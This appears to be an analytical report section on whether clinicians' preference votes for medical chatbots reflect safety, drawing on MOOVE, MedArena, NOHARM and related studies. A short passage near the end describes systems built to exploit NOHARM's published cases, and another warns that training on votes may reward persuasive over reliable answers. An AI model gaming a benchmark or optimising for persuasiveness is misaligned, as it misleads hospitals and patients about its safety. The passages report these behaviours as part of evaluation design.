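Elhassan and colleagues calculated how preference relates to safety across chatbots, separately for short and long answers. For short answers, preference had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy and 0.25 with harmlessness. For long answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14. None of the four is close to −0.61. With so few chatbots, even the fall from 0.62 to 0.01 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that clinicians check short answers properly but skim long ones.

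### What clinicians chose when safety differed

The best test in the study avoids the problem of unequal cases by looking at single votes. For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, Elhassan and colleagues checked whether the clinician had given better grades to the answer they chose. The chosen answer was graded less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% of cases and no better in 46.0%. They describe the 46.0% as carrying no positive safety signal.

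But "no better" includes ties as well as worse grades. Subtracting the 4.0% leaves 42.0% of comparisons in which the two answers had the same harmlessness grade, and the remaining 54.0% went to the safer answer. Among comparisons where the grades differed, the safer answer therefore won

54.0 / (54.0 + 4.0) = 93%

of the votes. The same calculation works for the other criteria.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen answer better | Same grade | Chosen answer worse | Votes for the better answer when grades differed |
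|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

The two answers' harmlessness grades differed in 58% of comparisons. If votes had nothing to do with safety, clinicians would have chosen the less harmless answer in about half of those, or 29% of all comparisons. They chose it in 4.0% of all comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least for a single vote.

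The ties are weak evidence for that claim. If two answers both give the right dose of an antibiotic and the right warnings, a clinician has to choose between them on some other ground, such as clarity. That vote doesn't measure safety, because the answers are equally safe. A tie would be more worrying if both answers were harmful, since one of them would still win the vote. The published rates should separate ties between safe answers from ties between harmful ones, because a hospital would react very differently to each, but they don't.

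Elhassan and colleagues also report that in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the graded safety criteria. In the other votes, about four in five, it was better on at least one.

### Did the grades follow the vote?

The 93% would mean much less if clinicians first decided which answer they liked and then gave it better grades, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview scores, distinguishes a valid halo from an invalid one. The halo is valid when an answer recommends a dangerous drug and a clinician marks it down for reasoning and accuracy as well as for harm. It is invalid when a clinician grades an answer as less safe because they dislike its layout, which makes the harmlessness grade misleading.

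In MOOVE, when an answer failed on accuracy or harmlessness, its grades on all the other criteria tended to be lower too. Elhassan and colleagues interpret this as a broad breakdown in the answer's quality. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if a general bad impression of the answer led graders to mark it down on everything.

There is experimental evidence that impressions spill over in this way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers saw some answers that a chatbot had written for a different question. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions asked them to judge whether statements were true regardless of the question. The raters weren't clinicians, who should be better at judging medical facts, but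 there is no reason to think clinicians are immune to this effect.

A rough calculation shows how strong the halo would have to be. Suppose a share *h* of the differing harmlessness grades simply copy the vote, and the rest have no connection with it. The vote and the grade will then agree in a share

h + (1 − h) / 2

of cases. To reach 93%, *h* would have to be 0.86. A halo could therefore explain the whole result only if about six in seven of these grades were copies. If half were copies, the remaining grades would still have to match the vote 86% of the time.

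Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also measured how well two clinicians agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, using 576 pairs of answers on which every reviewer had given the same overall verdict.

| Criterion | Agreement between clinicians (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Contextual fit | 0.615 |
| Clinical soundness | 0.509 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.446 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.398 |
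| Safety | 0.306 |

Clinicians did not simply copy their overall verdict into every grade, because agreement on these pairs would then have been close to perfect. It was far lower, especially for safety. A weaker halo effect is still possible, since one clinician might grade the winner as safer while another gives both answers the same harmlessness grade. Kappa also tends to be low when most judgments fall into one category, which may be true of safety if clinicians often see no difference.

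Elhassan and colleagues measured agreement on the grades of single answers and got a different order, with moderate agreement on harmlessness and weaker agreement on accuracy. Both results can be right, because two clinicians may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 0 or a +1 for accuracy and still agree that it is more accurate than the other answer in the pair. The 576 pairs were also easier to agree on, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had left out every pair with a disputed verdict.

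Those disputed pairs were the majority, as clinicians were unanimous on only 43% of the 1,325 pairs that at least two of them had reviewed. Across these pairs, kappa for the overall verdict was 0.223. The 93% therefore describes how well a clinician's vote matches that clinician's own view of safety. It would almost certainly be lower if someone else had graded the answers.

An analyst could run that test on the existing 1,325 pairs by comparing one clinician's vote with another clinician's harmlessness grades, which can't have been adjusted to fit the first clinician's choice. If the safer answer still won, say, 75% of the votes, most of the relationship would be real. The comparison wouldn't remove a bias that clinicians share. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes an older study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well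 with each other but their ratings still showed a halo effect.

Another problem is that comparing votes with grades can only reveal harms that the graders recognized. Hosking and colleagues varied how confident answers sounded and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose because an answer sounds authoritative, the answer may win the vote and also get a good grade for accuracy. The vote-level test would then count that vote as one for the more accurate answer.

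### The "safety" and "surface" signals

Elhassan and colleagues also asked which features of an answer best predict the vote. They fitted several logistic models, which estimate the chance that one answer beats the other. One used only the accuracy and harmlessness grades, which they call the true safety signal. Another used length, clarity and completeness, which they call the surface signal. Their measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-R²:

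R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(baseline)

*L* is the likelihood of all the votes, and the baseline model has no features. A value of 0 means the features don't improve prediction, and 1 means perfect prediction. The last column below converts this value into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the answer the clinician chose, assuming the baseline gives each answer a 50% chance.

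| Features in the model | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal, escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The MOOVE study concludes that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. But the difference is tiny, and the surface model had three features while the safety model had two. Adding features to a model can only improve its fit to the same votes.

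The two signals also overlap heavily. If they were separate, the full model would score about 0.551 + 0.588 = 1.14, which is impossible, rather than the 0.731 it scored. Adding the surface features to the safety grades raises the fit by at most 0.731 − 0.551 = 0.180, and adding the safety grades to the surface features raises it by about 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, is common to both. Accurate and harmless answers also tended to be clear and complete, or at least to be graded that way. The paper's percentages, 51.6% for surface and 48.3% for safety, don't show this overlap because they present the two signals as separate parts of a whole.

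The label "surface" is the bigger problem, because completeness, unlike a length count, often isn't a surface feature. An answer about chest pain that leaves out the advice to go to an emergency department is incomplete and unsafe for the same reason. In their instructions for a language-model judge, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues include "no material omission" in MOOVE's combined criterion for clarity and completeness.

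Omissions may even be the main way in which chatbots cause harm. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of real consultations mentioned earlier, specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Recommending a harmful action and leaving out an appropriate one both counted as errors, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share is partly due to strict scoring, because the automated grader often marked advice as missing when it was implied but not stated. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a chatbot might not treat as part of the question.

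*IatroBench* (2026) reports a similar result. All six models it tested scored higher for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28) than for harm from what they recommended (0.09 to 0.61). A language model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than physicians' ratings.

If completeness moved from the surface group to the safety group, safety would probably come out ahead. Clarity belongs partly to both groups, because a doctor can misread a muddled dosing schedule. Only length is clearly separate from medical content, and the published figures don't isolate its effect.

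The breakdown by specialty has the same weakness. The surface share was larger in all six groups with at least 100 comparisons, ranging from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues see this as a "fluency trap" that medical expertise doesn't prevent. The result could equally mean that urologists noticed when an answer left something out.

Refusals and referrals to other care explained almost none of the variation in votes, but clinicians may still care about them. They were rare, and a feature that appears in a few percent of answers can't explain much of the variation, even if every refusal loses.

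### How careful voters can favor a riskier chatbot

Clinicians can reject nearly every harmful answer they notice and still put a chatbot with many harmful answers at the top. Suppose a chatbot's answers are harmful 18% of the time, and it wins only 10% of those votes. If its other answers are excellent and win 65% of the time, its overall win rate is

0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 65% = 55%

That could be enough for first place. A chatbot that gives harmful answers 7% of the time might win fewer votes because its safe answers are a little less useful. A rating adds up these wins and losses, so many small advantages can outweigh a few serious failures.

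This explains how the 93% and the favorite's 18.0% can both be right. Clinicians' votes mostly agreed with their own safety judgments, so there is little support for the idea that style misled them. The correlation between preference and safety was near zero among chatbots that faced different cases, so the claim that preferred chatbots are generally less safe doesn't hold up either. But the chatbot ranked first by preference was not the one with the fewest harmful answers, and a hospital couldn't have learned this from the votes alone. The grades also showed where failures were concentrated, though some of the exact rates are doubtful.

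Separate grades also help when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training chatbots on human ratings, argues that people then build their overall judgment around whichever aspect stands out, and it recommends asking about each aspect separately. Outsiders can check MOOVE's headline result because the study did this, but they can't do the same with MedArena's votes.

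### Reversing unsafe wins

Elhassan and colleagues propose a ranking that combines votes with grades. When a clinician's grades mark an answer as unsafe or inaccurate, the other answer gets the win regardless of the vote. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to rank the chatbots again. Several conservative chatbots moved up, and some that clinicians had found persuasive moved down.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B by 52 votes to 48, a lead of 14 Elo points. In four of A's wins, the clinician graded A's answer as harmful and B's as safe. Reversing those four votes gives 48 to 52, so B leads by 14 points. If A had won 65 to 35, the same four reversals would have left A far ahead, at 61 to 39.

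In the vote-level test, clinicians chose the more harmful answer 4.0% of the time and the less accurate one 2.1% of the time. Reversing only those votes would change at most about 6% of the results, mainly affecting chatbots that were already close. A rule that reverses every win by a flagged answer would have a larger effect, but it could go wrong when both answers are bad. If two chatbots misread an ECG, the clinician will prefer the one that misread it less badly, and the rule would give the win to the other.

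A rule like that would also bring back the problem of some chatbots getting harder cases than others. Comparing answers to the same question partly protects a chatbot from being penalized for hard cases, but reversals depend on how often its answers fail, which depends on the cases it received. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the adjusted order depends on context and is not a definitive safety ranking.

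Even a perfect version would only rank the chatbots, without giving their failure rates. It would also count a reversed vote the same whether the answer had a notable flaw (−1) or was dangerous (−2). Keeping preference and harmlessness separate is simpler and loses less information. A hospital could set a limit on harmlessness failures, test every chatbot on the same cases, and use preference to choose among those that pass. With a limit of 10%, and taking MOOVE's rates at face value, it would reject the favorite, which had a failure rate of 18.0%, and pick the runner-up, which had a rate of 7.2%.

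## What a preference rating can and cannot show about safety

A hospital that sees a chatbot at the top of a clinician leaderboard may infer that it is the safest one to buy. That inference depends on five assumptions:

1. Raters notice the dangerous errors.
2. They weigh those errors above an answer's other qualities.
3. The questions include cases in which a bad answer could do serious harm.
4. An average over many votes reflects rare events.
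5. A good answer leads to good care.

Wu and colleagues don't make this inference for MedArena, and warn that clinicians may prefer answers that are wrong but persuasive. Each assumption is partly true, but the one about averages is the weakest because it fails even if all the others hold.

### Noticing a dangerous error

Seeing two answers side by side helps a doctor catch mistakes. If one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg, at least one is probably wrong, and the doctor can look up the correct dose. The comparison can also make it easier to notice when one answer leaves out a warning that the other includes.

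A pairwise preference doesn't reveal a safety problem when both answers leave out the same thing. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots, "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" The physician who graded the answers found all four inadequate, because the right advice depends on the stage of the pregnancy.

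Some errors also sound harmless to anyone outside the specialty. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby, but infants under six months should not drink water. A cardiologist might miss this error, which a pediatrician would probably catch. Draelos and colleagues matched questions to physicians' specialties, but MedArena's clinicians write their own questions, sometimes because they don't know the answer. They are least likely to spot a mistake when they vote on those questions.

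Doctors also disagree about what is unsafe. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, raters agreed less on safety (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50) than on other qualities. Agreement was better in NOHARM, a benchmark of specialist consultations by David Wu and colleagues. Three physicians rated each possible action, such as ordering a particular test, on a nine-point scale. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. This standard is lenient, but the result suggests that doctors mostly agree about the danger of an action once someone points it out. A doctor voting on chatbot answers has to spot a dangerous action in a long answer, or notice that a necessary one is missing, without that help.

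### Weighing it against everything else

Clinicians seldom vote for an answer they consider less safe. On MOOVE, when clinicians had graded one answer as safer than the other, they chose that answer in 93% of votes. This makes the second assumption the best supported of the five, at least for dangers the voter recognizes.

Whether medical advice is dangerous is sometimes a matter of judgment. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a slower infusion, with frequent monitoring and drugs to prevent a reaction. The NOHARM team presents GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. But a doctor might in good faith prefer Gemini's, because it follows the patient's wishes, gives practical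 steps and mentions the risk.

A vote can't record how serious a danger is, whereas NOHARM's main score weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one. The team chose these weights because they gave stable rankings, so although they distinguish severe errors from mild ones, they don't measure how much worse a severe error is for a patient.

### Asking the dangerous questions

Clinicians have asked MedArena questions where a bad answer could kill, such as when to start blood thinners after a recent stroke, or how to adjust insulin for a patient whose blood sugar keeps falling too low. But each chatbot answered few of them. Each of the twelve chatbots wrote about 262 of the answers that clinicians voted on, so if one question in 20 was this risky, each chatbot faced about 13. A chatbot that fails on 20% of such questions would then fail two or three times, and one that fails on 10%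 would fail once or twice, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

A question can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. When Draelos and colleagues entered "How do I know if it's heartburn?", GPT-4o listed signs that could falsely reassure someone having a heart attack. A clinician's question is less likely to omit something important, because the clinician has usually examined the patient and asked about other symptoms. A good rating from clinicians is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for patients to use alone.

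In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researcher Mahdi reports that subtle changes in a description dramatically changed chatbots' responses, for reasons nobody yet understands. A vote usually tests a single wording, whereas NOHARM has ten variants of each case, with added details that change how it looks but should not change the advice.

### Rare harm in an average

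Suppose chatbot A would win 55% of its votes against chatbot B if neither ever gave a dangerous answer. In fact, A's answers are dangerous 2% of the time and B's 0.5%. Suppose also that doctors spot every dangerous answer and always vote against it. A now wins when both answers are safe and the doctor prefers A's, or when only B's is dangerous:

0.98 × 0.995 × 55% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 54.1%

A's lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 29. This 6-point drop is far too small to detect on MedArena, where the top chatbot's interval extends from 35 points below its rating to 45 above.

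More votes would not solve the problem. Distinguishing 54.1% from 55% takes about 25,000 direct votes between the two chatbots, nearly as many as MOOVE collected for all 13 of its chatbots. Even then, the votes would show only that A wins about 54% of the time, not that it would have won 55% without its dangerous answers.

Under the same assumptions, A stays ahead until 9.5% of its answers are dangerous, which is 19 times B's rate. That threshold applies to voters who notice every dangerous answer and always vote against it. Real voters would miss or excuse some, so A could give dangerous answers even more often and still stay ahead.

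At the original rates, A gives 200 dangerous answers per 10,000 questions and B gives 50. A also wins about 820 more votes than it loses, or about 5.5 for each extra dangerous answer. A hospital might reject that trade-off if doctors liked A mainly for its layout, but it can't see the trade-off in a rating.

Grading answers one at a time is far more efficient. With about 860 graded answers from each chatbot, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 0.5%. Much smaller studies can miss even large differences. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* graded 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes, 60 from each of five chatbots. The share of unsafe answers was 5% for ChatGPT and 15% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao, but the differences between the five were not statistically significant. The researchers rightly warn that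 this doesn't show that the chatbots are equally safe. The same caution applies to the *Nature Medicine* comparison of general models and clinical tools, in which harm flags did not distinguish between the systems.

### The best of an unsafe list

A rating also measures a chatbot only relative to the others. Suppose chatbots A and B each give dangerous answers to one question in five, and doctors reject every dangerous answer. If A wins 55% of the votes between two safe answers, it wins 53% of all votes that have a winner and leads by 23 rating points. If neither chatbot gave dangerous answers, A would lead by 35 points. The leaderboard would look much the same in both cases, so the top chatbot could be unfit for use.

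Only the "prefer neither" votes give any evidence of this, and the evidence is weak. If the chatbots fail independently, both answers in the example are dangerous only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With the earlier rates of 2% and 0.5%, both would be dangerous in one vote out of 10,000.

A "neither" button is somewhat more useful than this, though, because chatbots tend to fail on the same questions. Draelos and colleagues found that all four chatbots gave a problematic answer, meaning one below the standard of a board-certified physician, to nine of 222 questions. If the chatbots had failed independently, this would have happened on about two. The correlations they report suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini both gave problematic answers to about 15% of the questions, while each gave them to about 30% overall. Even if doctors used the button perfectly when comparing these two, it would catch only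 about half of either chatbot's problematic answers.

The MedArena paper doesn't say how votes without a winner, such as "neither," affect the ratings. In their March 2025 slides, Wu and colleagues describe coding the winner of each comparison as +1 and the loser as −1, which gives such votes no value. The simplest reading is that they left these votes out of the Bradley–Terry fit. Since the published win rates probably count them, a "neither" vote may lower a chatbot's win rate without affecting its rating.

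Counting these votes as ties would bring the two ratings closer together but couldn't lower both. The Bradley–Terry model can't count them as losses for both chatbots, because it pairs every loss with a win. An Elo calculation could take points from both, but a new chatbot entering at 1000 would then look better only because the older ones had lost points.

A site could avoid these problems by publishing the share of each chatbot's comparisons that ended in "neither". That share would also depend on the opponent, so it would not be a failure rate. But if the shares were 3% in endocrinology and 30% in cardiology, a cardiologist would know to be careful with every chatbot on the list.

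### Unsafe answers to patients' questions

Draelos and colleagues measured harm more directly. In late 2024, they entered each of 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and children's health into the chatbots' public websites. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) and marked it as unsafe if following any part of it could harm a patient.

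| Chatbot | Unsafe answers | Problematic answers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 21.6% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 27.5% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 31.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 | 13.1% | 43.2% | 3.38 |

The paper's text does not give an unsafe rate for Gemini, but the only count that fits the published significance tests is 17 unsafe answers out of 222, or 7.7%.

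Ranking the chatbots by rating and by unsafe rate gives the same order except at the bottom, where GPT-4o has a better rating than Llama but gave one more unsafe answer (30 versus 29). So the ratings ordered these chatbots by safety quite well.

The ratings were much worse at showing the size of the differences in safety. GPT-4o's rating is only 0.06 points below Gemini's, but GPT-4o gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers. GPT-4o and Llama were about equally unsafe, but GPT-4o's rating is significantly higher, probably because Llama's answers had more false or outdated content and worse writing.

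The study may still overstate how well ratings indicate safety. The same physician made both judgments of each answer, so a halo effect is possible, and nobody checked for errors that this physician missed.

On MedArena, by contrast, GPT-4o ranked well above both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Grades from 1 to 5 and votes on an open website can give very different impressions of the same model, although the raters and questions also differed here.

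### Severe harm in specialist consultations

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and listed 4,249 actions someone might plausibly recommend. A chatbot makes an error if it recommends an action the physicians rated 3 or lower, or leaves out one they rated 7 or higher. The error counts as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

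A language model compares each chatbot's free-text answer with the list. Its judgments agreed with physicians' (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.78).

The team tested 20 general models and four clinical tools. Following a system's answer and doing nothing else could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice. The test used difficult consultations chosen for the purpose, so these figures don't estimate how often chatbots harm patients.

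Most of the severe errors were omissions, especially in the weaker systems. Doctors can miss these when they vote, because an answer that leaves out an urgent test can read just as well as one that includes it. Ranking systems only by their harmful recommendations can also mislead. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful recommendations (0.09) and Mistral Large the highest (0.61), but GPT-5.2 scored worse than Mistral Large for harmful omissions (1.13 against 0.86).

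NOHARM also provides the best evidence in favor of preference ratings. The first version of the study, from December 2025, compared safety scores for 31 models with their results on other benchmarks. Safety had a correlation of 0.64 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where the voters are members of the public and mostly not doctors, but no significant correlation with scores on the MedQA medical exam.

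A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in safety unexplained. A correlation this high is also easier to get when the models compared range from weak old ones to strong new ones. A hospital usually chooses among a few of the strongest models, which differ little in safety and preference, so the correlation among them is probably lower. No benchmark, including Chatbot Arena, correlated significantly with completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every important action.

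In the current version, the clinical tools did better than the best general models, whereas the clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study scored general models higher. The two studies may not have tested the same tools, but the contrast fits the idea that rating by a reader's overall impression favors fluent general models more than rating by a checklist does.

### When votes become a training target

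Developers also use votes to train chatbots. They usually train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. Elhassan and colleagues warn that if voters favor superficial features, such training may make chatbots more persuasive without making them more reliable. They base this warning on other research and did not test it themselves.

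Training on doctors' votes could still make a chatbot much safer. Suppose 10% of its answers contain a dangerous error and doctors notice four out of five of these errors. If training removes every kind of error that doctors notice, only 2% of answers will still be dangerous. But doctors miss the errors that remain, so further votes from similar doctors contain no information about them, and the chatbot's rating becomes a worse measure of safety than it was before the training.

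Making a chatbot safer also raises its rating only slightly. In the example of A and B, a developer who cut A's dangerous answers from 2% to 0.5% would gain about 6 rating points. On MedArena, a typical increase in bold text was associated with a gain of about 110 points. If even a tenth of that association is causal, adding bold text would raise the rating more than removing three-quarters of the dangerous answers, and it would be much easier.

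Safer answers may lose votes in some settings. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, researchers gave chatbots a standing instruction meant to reduce harmful answers. The answers became more reserved and less useful, with less advice a patient could act on. Voters who reward usefulness would favor the less reserved answers.

A more cautious chatbot is not always safer, because if it gives less advice it may leave out something important. Penalizing only harmful statements during training may therefore lead to omissions, while training only on doctors' votes may lead to confident errors. Developers need to penalize both, using grades from people who check each answer against a list of what it should contain.

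MedArena's rule against unreleased models doesn't remove this problem, because a released chatbot may already have been trained on votes from Chatbot Arena or elsewhere. If doctors and the public like the same features of an answer, that training will also raise the chatbot's rating on MedArena.

### From a good answer to good care

A chatbot's answer usually reaches a patient through a doctor, who may improve it, ignore it or misunderstand it. The NOHARM team studied how doctors use these answers in a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, which supports the idea that good answers help.

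The physicians left out many of the chatbot's good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers. Those who consulted the chatbot sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The trial scored written plans, so it doesn't show whether any patient would have done better.

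Clinicians also ignore good advice in real clinics. Kucharski describes an analysis of a language-model tool across almost 1,500 primary care visits in Kenya. The tool's recommendations matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions. Most of the ignored advice must have matched the guidelines, though some may have been unnecessary or impossible to follow with the available tests and drugs.

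Ignoring advice can also protect patients. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who likes OpenEvidence's answers, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient. But doctors may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Suppose chatbot A gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, and doctors who distrust it catch nine of ten such errors. Chatbot B gives dangerous advice only 0.5% of the time, but doctors trust it and catch just four in ten. Dangerous advice then gets past doctors for 0.2% of A's patients and 0.3% of B's, so even a perfect measure of the answers would rank B higher although A is safer for patients.

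There is little evidence on how these systems affect patients. In July 2026, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of them improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center, responded to a similar concern by saying that nobody expects reference material to improve outcomes by itself. His argument is reasonable for a tool that looks up doses, but less so for one that recommends treatment. Science News reports that Mahdi's team found none of the models it tested ready for direct patient care. The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI named the use of AI chatbots in medicine the top health technology hazard of 2026.

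### What would test safety

A safety test should give every chatbot the same cases, including many in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Such cases are rare in practice, so the test should contain more of them than a hospital sees and then adjust for this. If a chatbot fails on 20% of emergencies and 1% of routine questions, and emergencies make up 5% of a hospital's questions, its expected failure rate there is

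0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

Most of the cases should stay private. NOHARM published 30% of its cases and kept the rest secret. It also built two systems that exploited the published cases, to see what cheating would look like. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the real systems showed this pattern.

Specialists should then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and count omissions as well as harmful advice. The results should include the failure rate at each level of severity, with an interval. If graders find no dangerous answers among *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A typical MedArena chatbot has about 262 answers, so if specialists had graded them all and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 answers, none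 of them dangerous.

The last step is a trial that randomly assigns clinics or doctors to work with or without the chatbot, then counts outcomes such as emergency admissions and deaths. If 2% of patients suffer serious harm under usual care and a chatbot would halve that, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing two good chatbots takes far more patients, about 43,000 in each group if 1.2% came to harm with one and 1.0% with the other. A hospital is therefore more likely to choose a chatbot by its failure rates, then use a trial to check whether it improves on usual care.
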